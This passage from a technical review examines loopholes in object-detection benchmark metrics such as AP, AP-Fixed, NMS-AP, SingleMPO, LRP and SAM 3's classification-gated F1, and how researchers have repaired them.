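| Both of class A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One of class A, one of class B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The second list replaces a detection that is certain with a doubtful one, yet it scores higher. This is because the second A accounts for only half of class A's AP, while the B prediction accounts for all the AP that class B can get.

The same trick works on LVIS itself. Dave and colleagues kept only a Mask R-CNN model's 10,000 most confident predictions for each class across the whole validation set, before applying the usual limit of 300 per image. This discarded many fairly confident predictions for frequent classes, and less confident ones for rare classes took their places. AP rose from 22.6 to 23.8, and AP for rare classes from 12.6 to 15.5, although the model had not changed. Dave and colleagues compare the overall gain to that of a typical new method at CVPR, a leading computer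 vision conference.

Raising the limit had a larger effect. With 10,000 predictions allowed per image, AP reached 26.1 and rare-class AP 19.8, so the original limit had been excluding many correct detections of rare objects. On COCO, a higher limit raised AP only from 37.4 to 37.5. Dave and colleagues attribute this mainly to COCO having far fewer classes. When they restricted the LVIS test to its 337 rare classes, a higher limit added only 0.5 points, compared with 3.4 for the full set.

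The proposed repair, AP-Fixed, drops the limit on predictions per image and gives each class its own allowance of 10,000 predictions across the 20,000 images in the validation set. This recovers 98.5% of the AP available without a limit and only doubles the size of the results file. A limit of 5,000 predictions per image would make the file 15 times larger.

Dave and colleagues then retested techniques that researchers had adopted for detecting rare classes. The table gives the change in AP from adding each one to a detector.

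| Technique | Original limit | AP-Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimate of whether a box holds any object | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| Class-aware sampling | +0.8 | −1.3 |
| Retraining the final classifier | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| BaGS loss | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| Federated loss | +2.4 | +0.8 |
| Repeat factor sampling | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| Larger network (ResNeXt-101) | +3.9 | +3.2 |

The two sampling methods show the model more training images of rare classes. The two losses, BaGS and Federated, reduce the penalty for predicting a rare class during training. Dave and colleagues found that these losses raised the confidence of rare-class predictions relative to frequent ones, which helped the rare-class predictions rank among the 300. Under AP-Fixed, rare-class predictions no longer have to rank among the 300, and most of the advantage disappears.

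The larger network kept most of its gain, as expected if AP measures detection quality well once classes stop competing. But the table's results for each technique may not hold for other detectors. With a stronger detector, the Federated loss still added 1.7 points under AP-Fixed, and 3.2 under the original limit.

AP-Fixed also doesn't measure whether confidence scores are comparable across classes, which users need. Because it ranks each class separately, a detector could give every banana a confidence above 0.5 and every person one below 0.5 without losing any AP. A user who applied a threshold of 0.5 to all classes would see the bananas but none of the people. Dave and colleagues therefore propose a second metric, AP-Pool, which puts the predictions for all classes into one ranked list and calculates a single precision-recall curve. To score well, a detector has to rank correct predictions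 of every class above wrong predictions of any class.

The result for the Federated loss was different under AP-Pool, which rose by 2.2 points, from 25.6 to 27.8. The original metric had therefore partly rewarded a real improvement in how confidence scores compare across classes. Rescaling each class's scores separately, using the training images, raised AP-Pool by another 1.7 points but lowered the pooled score for rare classes from 16.1 to about 13. That drop hardly affected the total because AP-Pool gives every object equal weight, so frequent classes dominate it. Dave and colleagues recommend AP-Pool as a supplement to AP-Fixed.

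Five years later, AP-Fixed is used alongside the original metric but has not replaced it. *VL-DINO* (2026), which presents a detector that accepts class names as text, reports 38.1 on the original metric and 40.2 on AP-Fixed for its larger model. The two metrics can still show different amounts of progress. The medium-sized model in *OV-DEIM* (2026) improves on earlier work by 7.21% in AP for rare classes, but is only comparable to it on the fixed version of that score.

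Other work still uses the official limit of 300 predictions per image. *The Cost of Omission* (2026) compares detectors set to detect eight LVIS classes with the same detectors set to detect all 1,203. One detector returned about 525,000 predictions for the eight classes when set to detect only those, and about 66,000 for them when all the classes shared the limit. The paper warns that this makes the full-vocabulary score a weak reference.

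### Contradictory labels for one object

Open-vocabulary detectors such as VL-DINO look for whatever a user describes in words. Category hedging is more serious in these models because two descriptions can differ by a single word and contradict each other. *How to Evaluate the Generalization of Detection?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that GLIP, one such detector, outlined the same cat as both "cat that is sitting" and "cat that is not sitting".

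Yao and colleagues give an example with one red car and one blue car. A model that can detect cars but not their colours outlines each car twice, once as "red car" and once as "blue car". Each class then has one correct prediction and one wrong one, so precision is 0.5 at full recall. They conclude that AP is 0.5 for both classes, although the model cannot distinguish red from blue.

This model's lowest possible score is 0.5, which it gets when the wrong car ranks first in each class. If the right car ranks first, AP is 1, so a model that ordered the two cars at random would average 0.75.

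To test for this, Yao and colleagues built OVDEval, a benchmark of about 20,000 images in nine parts. Every part except the one that uses ordinary COCO classes includes "hard negatives", labels that resemble the correct one but do not apply. The wrong labels for colour name the same object in other colours, and those for relationships keep the people and objects but change the verb.

OVDEval's metric, NMS-AP, filters predictions before the usual AP calculation. For each annotated object, the evaluator gathers all predictions that overlap it with an IoU above 0.5, whatever their labels. It then applies non-maximum suppression (NMS) to these predictions across all classes at once, rather than one class at a time. Only the predictions that survive, and those that were not gathered for any object, count towards AP.

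Deleting false positives cannot lower AP. Any fall from AP to NMS-AP must therefore come from correct predictions that the cleaning step removed, typically because a wrong label for the same object had a higher score. The falls were large. These are the averages over the nine parts:

| Detector | AP | NMS-AP |
|---|---|---|
| OmDet | 39.2 | 25.9 |
| Grounding DINO | 33.7 | 25.3 |
| GLIP | 29.9 | 18.4 |
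| FIBER | 27.0 | 18.0 |
| MDETR | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Detic | 16.7 | 16.0 |

Detic, which came last on AP, passed MDETR. Yao and colleagues explain that Detic already removes overlapping candidate regions internally, so it had few contradictory boxes to lose. On landmarks it rose from third to first, because its score stayed at about 30 while GLIP's fell from 36.4 to 20.3 and OmDet's from 32.4 to 26.3. OmDet, which comes from some of the same researchers as the benchmark, leads both columns, but the repair cut its lead over Grounding DINO from 5.5 points to 0.6.

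Scores fell more where the labels were easier to confuse. Grounding DINO dropped from 35.3 to 10.7 on relationships, but only from 55.3 to 52.5 on COCO's ordinary classes. Some of the loss on COCO may be unrelated to labels, because the cleaning step, like any NMS, can also delete a well-fitting box in favour of a looser one with a higher score, or delete a correct box for a nearby object.

NMS-AP remains in use for its original purpose. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *What "Not" to Detect*, report it beside AP on the part of OVDEval that tests negation, with descriptions such as "dog that is not black". The two metrics reversed the order of APE-Ti, a specialised detector, and Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a general model that handles both images and text:

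| Model | AP | NMS-AP |
|---|---|---|
| APE-Ti | 50.5 | 32.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 37.8 | 35.9 |

Kang and colleagues also trained Grounding DINO on captions that contain negations. Their final version raised AP by 3.2 points and NMS-AP by 10.8. A researcher who chose between settings by AP alone would have rejected one of their intermediate versions, which lowered AP from 54.0 to 52.8 but raised NMS-AP from 36.8 to 43.9 and cut the false positive rate from 63% to 49%.

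### When the top label is wrong

NMS-AP assumes that one label per object is enough and that the most confident one should count. *ELSA* (Hosseini, Cipriano and colleagues, 2024) disputes this. Its benchmark contains 934 street photographs from New York, with more than 4,300 boxes around people and groups. The labels describe how many people there are, whether they are walking, standing or sitting, and what else they are doing. Several labels can apply at once, since a person can be alone, walking and talking on the phone.

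Hosseini and colleagues make two objections to NMS-AP. If a wrong label scores 0.51 and the right one 0.50, NMS-AP deletes the right one, and the model gets no credit for coming close. If the right label scores slightly higher, the model gets full credit despite the near-tie. A model that gives "sitting", "walking" and "running" nearly equal scores for one person has not recognised what the person is doing, whichever label scores highest.

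Their alternative, Dynamic Box Aggregation (DBA), groups predictions that overlap closely and keeps every one whose score is within a set distance of the group's highest. If the labels it keeps contradict each other, for example "sitting" and "walking" for the same person, all of them count as false positives. If they are compatible, the evaluator compares each with the annotation. DBA therefore penalises contradictory labels with similar scores but allows several true descriptions of the same person.

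Hosseini and colleagues tested seven versions of four detectors at four levels of detail. NMS-AP was exactly zero in 15 of the 28 cases, while AP calculated with DBA was always above zero. They take this as evidence that DBA recovers correct predictions that NMS-AP discards.

The results are too weak to settle the matter. The highest score in the comparison was 1.05%, and most were far lower, so the detectors failed almost completely under either metric. DBA often gave a lower score than NMS-AP where NMS-AP was not zero. For example, the largest version of Grounding DINO scored 0.17% overall with DBA and 0.57% with NMS-AP. Hosseini and colleagues also tuned the permitted distance between scores separately for each detector to get the best balance of precision and recall. This brings back the need to set a threshold, which AP was designed to avoid.

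A zero from NMS-AP can also be the right score. Someone who asks a robot to fetch the red cup needs its first choice to be correct, and a close second does not help. The objection is stronger when two descriptions can both be true, because NMS-AP then deletes correct predictions. Whether the repair is fair therefore depends on whether the benchmark's labels exclude one another. Most of OVDEval's hard negatives do, but many of ELSA's labels do not.

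### Several masks for one person

A scene graph records the relations between objects in an image as triplets such as "person – drinking – bottle". In the panoptic version, the model must also outline each object with a mask. The usual score is mean recall at 50. The model submits 50 triplets for each image, and the evaluator calculates the share of annotated relations the model found for each relation type, then averages these shares so that common relations don't dominate the result.

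The metric allows only one relation for each pair of objects. *A Fair Ranking and New Model for Panoptic Scene Graph Generation* (Lorenz, Pest and colleagues, 2024) found that the standard evaluation did not enforce this rule. It treated several masks of the same object as different objects if each overlapped the annotated mask with an IoU above 0.5. A model that outlined a person three times and a bottle twice could therefore submit up to six relations for one real pair.

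Lorenz and colleagues give an example in which a model is most confident that a person is eating a bottle, but a second pair of masks has the correct relation, "drinking". The old evaluation, which they call MultiMPO (multiple masks per object), gives full credit. Their replacement, SingleMPO, merges masks that show the same object and combines the relations between each pair, keeping the highest score for each type of relation. The model's answer is then a single relation, "eating", which gets no credit.

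The correction mainly affected one-stage models, which find objects and relations together. Two-stage models take their masks from a separate segmentation model and then classify the relation between each pair of objects. Those masks do not overlap, so two-stage models had never benefited from the loophole.

| Model | Type | MultiMPO | SingleMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLo | one-stage | 37.6 | 18.3 |
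| Pair-Net | one-stage | 28.5 | 19.6 |
| PSGTR | one-stage | 20.8 | 11.6 |
| PSGFormer | one-stage | 18.3 | 8.2 |
| VCTree | two-stage | 10.2 | 17.6 |
| MOTIFS | two-stage | 10.1 | 16.3 |
| IMP | two-stage | 7.9 | 9.8 |
| GPS-Net | two-stage | 7.5 | 14.5 |

HiLo lost 19.3 points and fell behind Pair-Net, while VCTree, MOTIFS and GPS-Net passed both PSGTR and PSGFormer. But the gains of the two-stage models, up to 7.4 points for VCTree, came from a newer segmentation model rather than from the new protocol. Lorenz and colleagues had also switched these models to MaskDINO, arguing that a fair comparison needs up-to-date masks.

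*DSFlash* (Lorenz, Kovganko and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same university, includes results that can be used to separate the effects of the two changes. It applies the SingleMPO rules and lists VCTree and MOTIFS with both an older segmentation stage and MaskDINO. With the older stage, VCTree and MOTIFS score 10.1 and 9.6, close to their original results. The change of rules alone would therefore have put both ahead of PSGFormer, at 8.2, but they needed better masks to pass PSGTR, at 11.6.

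The number of duplicates does not explain how much each model lost. After merging masks, Lorenz and colleagues removed an average of 89 duplicate relations per image from PSGFormer's output, 36 from HiLo's, 23 from Pair-Net's and only 4 from PSGTR's. Yet PSGTR lost 9.2 points, slightly more than Pair-Net. A duplicate raises recall only if it adds a different, correct relation, so a few well-chosen alternatives can raise recall more than dozens of repeats.

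Extra relations can be correct, since a person can hold a bottle and drink from it at the same time, but only about 3% of the annotated pairs in this dataset have more than one relation. A second metric, mean no-graph-constraint recall, allows every model several relations per pair. HiLo leads the eight older models on this metric with 40.5, just ahead of VCTree with 39.4, while Pair-Net comes last with 21.5. HiLo's extra relations therefore contain useful information. Its original score of 37.6 was misleading because other models in the ranking had only one prediction for each pair.

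Lorenz and colleagues showed how easily someone could exploit the old rules on purpose. Their two-stage model, DSFormer, scores 30.7 under SingleMPO. They copied each of its relations once for every possible type, ranked the copies by the model's scores and evaluated the result under MultiMPO. The score rose to 50.1 without retraining.

*DSFlash* shows that SingleMPO was still in use in 2026, but the paper comes from the group that proposed the protocol, so it is not evidence of wider adoption.

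### Loopholes that remain

Nobody can close a loophole until someone notices it. LVIS was about two years old when Dave and colleagues published their analysis, and so was the scene-graph benchmark when Lorenz and colleagues published theirs. In the meantime, researchers were using the faulty scores to choose designs. The next loophole may also look quite different, as the copying of whole tracks did in video tracking.

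With the repairs, a lucky guess still adds to the score and a wrong one at the bottom of the list doesn't lower it. AP-Fixed allows more of these guesses. A detector may submit 10,000 predictions for a rare LVIS class, which has an average of 3.6 annotated objects in the validation set. Dave and colleagues found that AP rose with the allowance, from 21.9 at 1,000 predictions per class to 25.6 at 10,000 and 26.0 at 30,000.

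The old limit on LVIS also had the useful side effect of penalising duplicates, because they took up places that other predictions could have filled. Dave and colleagues tested this by raising the NMS overlap threshold from an IoU of 0.5 to 0.9. Duplicates of frequent objects then crowded out predictions of rare ones, and rare-class AP fell from 13.3 to 5.2, compared with a fall from 18.8 to 15.5 under AP-Fixed. Overall AP still dropped sharply under both metrics, since many of these duplicates had high scores and ranked above correct predictions. Low-scoring duplicates would have lowered AP much less, and under AP-Fixed they no longer compete for space with other classes.

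AP-Pool might seem to discourage category hedging, because it puts every label in the same list. The earlier example of the dog, the cat and the mislabelled sheep shows that it need not. Suppose the wrong label on the sheep ranks third. Pooled AP is then 0.67. If the model adds its six further labels and the correct one, "sheep", comes last of all, precision at full recall is 3/9:

AP-Pool = 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3/9 = 0.78

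This is the same gain that hedging brought under ordinary mean AP, and it would be larger if "sheep" ranked higher among the extra labels.

NMS-AP removes that gain. It keeps only the most confident label for the sheep, which is the wrong label, and the score returns to 0.67. But it can increase the gain from spatial hedging. In the earlier example of shifted copies, the fourth copy happened to match an object the model had missed, which raised AP from 0.75 to 0.875. If the first three copies lie over objects the model has already detected, NMS-AP deletes them before scoring. The fourth copy then moves up from rank eight to rank five, and the score rises to 0.95. NMS-AP cleans up the model's output using the annotations, which a user does not have.

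SingleMPO still lets a model guess unlikely relations between other pairs of objects. The dataset has an average of 5.6 annotated relations per image, but a model may submit 50, and mean recall does not penalise wrong answers. Lorenz, Kovganko and colleagues explain that they have to rely on recall because the annotators did not record which relations are absent. An unannotated relation may be false, or the annotators may have left it out. Penalising false relations would therefore require new annotations as well as a new rule.

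## The case for scoring the output at one threshold

The repaired benchmarks still score a ranked list of predictions, most of them with average precision (AP). Other metrics ignore the ranking. The evaluator discards every prediction below a confidence threshold and scores the rest as a finished answer, since those are the predictions an apple-counting program would receive. Every duplicate that remains counts as an error, whatever its rank.

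F1 is the simplest score of this kind, but it counts a match with a barely good enough outline the same as one with a perfect outline. Panoptic quality and LRP error also account for how well the outlines fit.

### Panoptic quality and LRP error

Panoptic quality is the metric that scored DETR's finished maps in panoptic segmentation. Oksuz and colleagues report that Kirillov and colleagues, who proposed it in 2019, discarded confidence scores because these make a machine's output inconsistent with the way people perceive objects. The metric adds up the IoU of every true positive and divides by a count of matches and mistakes:

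panoptic quality = (sum of IoU over the true positives) / (TP + ½FP + ½FN)

Panoptic quality equals the average IoU of the true positives multiplied by F1. If a model finds both apples in an image, each with an IoU of 0.8, and adds one false positive, F1 is 0.8 and panoptic quality is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

LRP (localisation-recall-precision) error measures mistakes, so lower values are better:

LRP = (sum of (1 − IoU)/(1 − τ) over the true positives + FP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN)

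Here τ is the IoU that a match requires, normally 0.5. Each false positive or missed object counts as one full error. Each match counts as a partial error, from 0 for a perfect outline to 1 for one that only just qualifies. At τ = 0.5, the box that was 20 pixels too far to the right, with an IoU of 0.67, would count as two thirds of an error. LRP is the average error over all matches, false positives and missed objects, and it reaches 1 when nothing matches.

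Oksuz and colleagues also split LRP into three parts:

localisation part = average of (1 − IoU) over the true positives

false-positive part = FP / (TP + FP) = 1 − precision

false-negative part = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall

The total is a weighted combination of the parts. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* shows why the parts are worth reporting with an example of two imaginary detectors. The first finds half the objects in an image and produces no false positives. The second finds all of them but adds a near-duplicate of each. Both have an AP of 0.5, although the second detector gets this score only if the near-duplicates rank ahead of the correct boxes.

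With four objects and perfect outlines, the first detector has two matches and two misses, so its LRP is 2/4. The second has four matches and four false positives, so its LRP is 4/8. Panoptic quality is 0.67 for both. Neither score separates the two detectors, but the components of LRP do. The first detector has a false-negative component of 0.5 and a false-positive component of 0, while the second has 0 and 0.5. The false-positive component doesn't distinguish duplicates from boxes on leaves or sky, so Jena and colleagues propose a separate measure, duplicate confusion.

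Panoptic quality and LRP differ mainly in how they treat a match that barely qualifies. Suppose an image has one object and one prediction. As the prediction's IoU passes 0.5, panoptic quality jumps from 0 to 0.5, while LRP starts to fall smoothly from 1. Oksuz and colleagues regard the jump as a flaw because it gives too much weight to finding objects relative to outlining them, but someone who mainly wants an accurate count might prefer it.

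### Optimal LRP and the eight copies

LRP needs a finished set of predictions, and most detectors return a long list with confidence scores. Oksuz and colleagues therefore calculate LRP at every possible threshold and keep the lowest value:

optimal LRP = the minimum of LRP(s) over all confidence thresholds s

The result changes only when the threshold passes a prediction's score, so the software only needs to try those scores. It finds the minimum for each class separately, then averages the minimums. The threshold that gives a class its minimum is also a recommended setting for that class.

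The earlier example of shifted copies shows how LRP and optimal LRP differ. There, a model with four predictions for four objects added eight copies, and one of them, at rank eight, matched the object it had missed. If all the matching outlines are perfect, the scores are as follows:

| Output | AP (higher is better) | F1 (higher is better) | LRP (lower is better) | Optimal LRP (lower is better) |
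|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four predictions | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| The same, with eight copies | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The original output has three matches, one false positive and one miss, so LRP is 2/5. With the copies, it has four matches and eight false positives, so LRP rises to 8/12. F1 and LRP both get worse while AP improves. With perfect outlines, F1 and LRP always rank outputs in the same order, because each can be calculated from the other.

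Optimal LRP doesn't change when the copies are added. Before the copies, the best threshold keeps the three correct predictions and drops the wrong one, which leaves one of the four objects missed and gives an LRP of 1/4. That threshold is still the best after the copies are added. Lowering it far enough to include the lucky copy would also let in four false positives and raise LRP to 4/8.

This is an instance of a general claim by Oksuz and colleagues that including very low-precision detections raises AP by increasing recall but doesn't affect optimal LRP, which is the value at one confidence threshold, usually well above the low-confidence tail. The claim depends on the precision being very low. If the lucky copy had been at rank five, ahead of the other seven, optimal LRP would have fallen to 1/5 and the guess would have improved the model's score.

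Optimal LRP therefore removes the reward for a long tail but doesn't penalise it, so developers have no reason to add or delete the copies. In this example, the copies would lower the model's score only if it were measured at the threshold people use.

### Detectors with equal average precision

On COCO, the difference between AP and optimal LRP is usually small. Oksuz and colleagues compared 22 object detectors, and the two metrics put most of them in nearly the same order. The clearest illustration of what LRP adds is a pair with the same AP, shown here with every figure multiplied by 100:

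| Detector | AP | Optimal LRP | Localisation part | False-positive part | False-negative part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATSS | 39.4 | 68.6 | 15.4 | 30.3 | 46.6 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 39.4 | 67.6 | 17.2 | 24.2 | 44.3 |

ATSS draws tighter boxes than Faster R-CNN, but at its best threshold it makes more false positives and misses more objects. A user who wants a reliable count would do better with Faster R-CNN, but their AP scores don't show this.

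AP and optimal LRP also rank two detectors differently, though the reversal is small. A version of RetinaNet scores 39.2 on AP, slightly below ATSS, but has a better optimal LRP, at 67.5 against 68.6 (lower is better). The AP gap is wider for some single classes. On broccoli, ATSS leads another version of Faster R-CNN by 24.1 to 22.0 on AP but has a slightly worse optimal LRP, at 81.6 against 81.2.

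Oksuz and colleagues point to low-precision detections in the tails of the broccoli curves, which still add to AP. Judging by their own figures, the tail seems to be only part of the explanation. At the lenient IoU threshold of 0.5, Faster R-CNN is slightly ahead on AP, at 43.6 to 43.3. ATSS gains its overall lead at strict thresholds, where its tighter boxes help. The reversal therefore reflects both how much weight each metric gives to box fit and how it treats low-confidence predictions.

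A more practical argument for LRP is that it needs no interpolation. When Oksuz and colleagues scored one RetinaNet model on PASCAL VOC, its AP was 77.3 with PASCAL's software and 80.0 with COCO's, which approximates the area under the curve differently. Optimal LRP was 56.8 with both.

### SAM 3 and classification-gated F1

Until recently, these metrics were mostly optional alternatives reported beside AP. SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, came with a benchmark whose main score uses a fixed threshold. The model, one of the four in the plant study, takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every object that fits it. Nicolas Carion, the first author of the SAM 3 paper, also led the work on DETR, which makes extra guesses.

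*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson et al., 2025) evaluates only predictions with a confidence above 0.5, and gives several reasons for not relying on AP. Averaging AP over COCO's 80 classes is feasible, but the SAM 3 benchmark has tens of thousands of phrases, and most appear only once in the test images, so noise would dominate the average. Calculating a full precision-recall curve for every phrase would also take too much computation. AP also ignores calibration, so a model can score well and still be hard to use because users don't know which confidence scores to trust.

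Plain F1 is also a poor fit for the benchmark, according to Carion and colleagues, because many of its questions concern absent objects. In SA-Co/Gold, the most carefully annotated part, 84% of the image-phrase pairs have no matching object. For these pairs, F1 gives a model no credit for correctly returning nothing but lowers its score for returning something. Carion and colleagues therefore measure two abilities separately and multiply the results.

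The first factor, positive micro F1 (pmF1), measures how well the model finds and outlines objects when the phrase applies. The evaluator adds up true positives, false positives and false negatives over all such pairs, calculates F1 at each of COCO's ten IoU thresholds and averages the results. It matches masks to objects in the combination with the highest total IoU, so confidence has no effect after the initial cut.

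The second factor tests whether the model knows if the object is there at all. For each image-phrase pair, the evaluator checks only whether the model returned any mask. It summarises the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

These counts refer to whole images, and TN is the number of correct empty answers. The main score, classification-gated F1 (cgF1), is the product:

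cgF1 = 100 × pmF1 × MCC

Suppose a test has 100 image-phrase pairs and the object is present in 16. One model returns masks for 14 of the 16 and for 8 of the other 84, which gives an MCC of 0.69. A second model hedges by returning masks for all 16 and for 80 of the other 84, which gives an MCC of 0.09. If both have a pmF1 of 0.66, the first scores 46 and the second 6.

This penalises category hedging once the extra labels pass the threshold. *From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adopted cgF1 for a test with 2,146 edited images, each paired with a correct phrase and a misleading one. In one image, a suitcase has the markings of a giraffe, so "suitcase" is right and "giraffe" is wrong. Grounded SAM 2, which combines a detector with an earlier SAM model, returned a mask for 94.5% of the misleading phrases. It was nearly as good as SAM 3 at outlining objects that were present,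 with a pmF1 of 60.3 against 65.4, but its cgF1 was 9.9 against SAM 3's 38.5.

Spatial hedging affects the score less consistently. Each duplicate above 0.5 is a false positive and lowers pmF1 if the phrase applies. If it doesn't, the evaluator penalises twenty false masks no more heavily than one, because it checks only whether the model returned anything.

Duplicates can survive a threshold of 0.5. Carion and colleagues noticed that SAM 3 sometimes outlines every object in a group and then the group as a whole. The extra outline made its counts wrong, so they added a suppression step that compares the overlap with the area of the smaller mask, which catches a small mask inside a large one. On CountBench, where models count the objects in a picture, the step raised the accuracy of an internal version from 84.8% to 94.0%.

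Multiplying the two factors creates an oddity of its own. In the hardest part of the test by Liang and colleagues, an editing program turns objects into other materials, such as an aeroplane made of cloud, where "cloud" is right and "real airplane" is wrong. Most models there did worse than chance at judging which phrase applied, so their MCC was negative:

| Model | MCC | pmF1 | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
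| SAM 3 | −0.241 | 43.8 | −10.5 |
| OpenSeeD | −0.613 | 6.6 | −4.0 |

OpenSeeD, another segmentation model, is worse on both factors but has the higher score. When MCC is below zero, better masks make cgF1 more negative. This doesn't affect ordinary comparisons, where MCC is positive, but cgF1 can't rank models whose recognition is poor enough to make MCC negative, so their factors have to be read separately.

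### Models that give no confidence scores

With some models, evaluators have little choice but to score the finished answer. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and replies in text, can write out the coordinates of boxes, but it often gives no confidence scores, so evaluators can't rank the boxes.

Bekhouche, Zidi and colleagues (2026) refuse to calculate AP for such models in *WasteBench*, a benchmark that combines six public collections of waste images, from sorting-plant conveyor belts to rivers. If an evaluator assigned every box a confidence of 1.0 and ran the usual software, AP would depend on the order of the images and, within each image, the order in which the model happened to write the boxes.

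The order in which software reads the boxes can change AP a lot. Suppose a model returns four boxes for two apples, and two of the boxes are correct. AP is 1 if the software reads the correct boxes first and 0.5 if it reads them last, while F1 is 0.67 in either case. Oksuz and colleagues describe another convention, which treats the whole output as one point on the precision-recall curve, so AP equals precision times recall. This removes the effect of the arbitrary order, but the result no longer measures a ranking, which is what AP is for.

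Evaluators can also create a ranking by sorting the boxes by area or asking the model to write a confidence beside each one. Sorting by area would reward a model whose large boxes happen to be its most reliable. Self-reported confidence might be informative, but AP would then depend partly on how well the model rates its own answers and how the evaluator worded the request.

Bekhouche and colleagues instead report precision, recall and F1 at an IoU of 0.5, keeping every box that a vision-language model returns. For comparison, they run detectors on the same images with a confidence threshold of 0.25. These are the F1 scores for finding any kind of waste and for also naming its material:

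| Model | Type | Any waste | By material |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2-Base | detector | 0.452 | 0.363 |
| Grounding DINO-Tiny | detector | 0.313 | 0.241 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | vision-language model | 0.249 | 0.326 |

A second vision-language model, Florence-2-Base, scored 0.172 for any waste. It always returned at least one box, even when nothing in the image matched the request, while Qwen3-VL-2B could return an empty list. Bekhouche and colleagues attribute Qwen's higher precision (0.393 against 0.337) to this difference.

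Other comparisons use both kinds of score, but not for every model. Carion and colleagues give cgF1 but no AP for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's general-purpose model. *Mixture-of-Thought-Tokens* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 beside mAP on COCO. With text prompts, the vision-language model Rex-Omni-3B has an F1 of 52.9 and no mAP, while Qwen 3.5-27B has an F1 of 50.6 and an mAP of 38.8. Only the F1 column allows a comparison of these two models. It is also easier to interpret than the mAP column, because Gao and colleagues don't explain in their main text how they ranked the boxes from general models such as Qwen.

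### Whose threshold?

A score at one threshold ignores performance at all the others, which AP was designed to include. It can also favour the model the threshold was chosen for. One might suspect this of SAM 3, since the same team built the model, the benchmark and the metric, and the threshold of 0.5 is SAM 3's default.

Carion and colleagues did not hold rival detectors to 0.5. They tried thresholds in steps of 0.1 and chose the one with the best cgF1 for detecting boxes on LVIS, the benchmark with 1,203 classes. They then used that threshold on all the other datasets. The table gives box-detection results, with AP-Fixed as the version of AP:

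| Model | Threshold | AP on LVIS | cgF1 on LVIS | cgF1 on SA-Co/Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 0.5 | 53.6 | 40.6 | 55.7 |
| OWLv2 (ensemble version) | 0.3 | 45.5 | 30.2 | 24.5 |
| LLMDet-L | 0.4 | 42.0 | 39.3 | 6.8 |

On the same benchmark, OWLv2 beats LLMDet-L by 3.5 points on AP but loses by 9.1 on cgF1. A badly chosen threshold probably doesn't explain this, because both models had thresholds tuned for cgF1. OWLv2 had also trained on part of LVIS, which makes its weak cgF1 more surprising. The new metric doesn't favour SAM 3 here either, since that model's lead over LLMDet-L shrinks from 11.6 points on AP to 1.3 on cgF1.

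The comparison on SA-Co/Gold is harder to judge. LLMDet-L drops to 6.8 there, far behind OWLv2. It may be poor at recognising when an unusual phrase doesn't apply, or a threshold tuned on LVIS may not suit the new phrases, and the results don't show which. SAM 3 had also trained on the kind of question used in the benchmark. In a separate experiment, adding misleading phrases to its training data raised MCC from 0.44 to 0.68, but pmF1 only from 62.4 to 62.8. That improvement helps anyone who asks for objects that may be absent, but models without such training are at a disadvantage that has little to do with the threshold.

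Tuning thresholds for competing models also adds another source of variation. Liang and colleagues followed the same procedure, with finer steps of 0.05, and chose 0.2 for the same version of OWLv2 that Carion and colleagues had set to 0.3. The finer steps can't explain the difference, since both searches included 0.2 and 0.3. Some other detail of the set-up must have changed the best threshold, and a reader who sees only the final scores would not know that it had changed.

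Using the same fixed threshold for every detector can be worse, as the plant study suggested. Bekhouche and colleagues used a threshold of 0.25. YOLOE, a detector that takes text prompts, had high precision but very low recall at that threshold because most of its confidence scores were below it. The threshold may not have suited the other detectors either. Qwen3-VL-2B's lead over Grounding DINO-Tiny on materials, 0.326 to 0.241, might be smaller at a threshold chosen for Grounding DINO.

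Optimal LRP avoids these disputes by using each model's best threshold for each class, but finding that threshold requires the annotations of the test images. The score therefore measures the output a user would get with a perfectly set threshold, which may be better than anyone will get in practice.

To show how much the choice of threshold matters, Oksuz and colleagues plot LRP against the confidence threshold for each class. The curve is fairly flat for Cascade R-CNN, so a slightly wrong threshold does little harm, but it has a pronounced dip for ATSS, where the choice matters much more. Publishing this curve beside the headline score would restore most of the information lost by scoring at a single threshold. It would also show users the confidence value at which each result occurs, which the precision-recall curve omits.

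## The case for measuring duplicates separately

Plotting LRP error against the confidence threshold shows how large a detector's error is at each threshold, but not what kinds of mistakes cause it. A developer needs to know whether the false positives are mostly duplicates, which better suppression would remove, or boxes on the background, which require better recognition.

Jena and colleagues therefore propose reporting two other metrics alongside average precision (AP). Duplicate confusion measures spatial hedging, and naming error measures category hedging. Lower values are better for both.

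Their supplementary examples show the gap they want to fill. On some COCO images, SOLOv2 gets the same AP with standard non-maximum suppression (NMS) as with Matrix NMS, its own soft suppression method, even though the Matrix NMS output contains several predictions for the same object.

### Duplicate confusion

To calculate duplicate confusion, the evaluator takes a model's predictions of one class in one image and links every two whose IoU reaches a chosen threshold. A chain of links can also connect two predictions that don't overlap enough themselves. The strength of a chain is the lowest confidence score anywhere on it, including both ends. If several chains connect the same two predictions, the strongest one counts:

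c(i, j) = the highest value, over all chains from i to j, of the lowest confidence score on the chain

If no chain connects them, c(i, j) is 0. For m predictions, where s(i) is the confidence score of prediction i:

duplicate confusion = (1/m) × the sum of s(j) × c(i, j) / s(i) over all ordered pairs of different predictions

Suppose a model draws three boxes, A, B and C, and labels each one "apple". Each box is 100 pixels square, with B 30 pixels to the right of A, and C 30 pixels to the right of B. Neighbouring boxes have an IoU of 0.54, while A and C have an IoU of 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 therefore links A to B and B to C, but not A to C. B has the lowest confidence score, 0.3, and lies on every chain, so every connection has a strength of 0.3.

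| Box | Confidence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3) / 0.9 = 0.3 |
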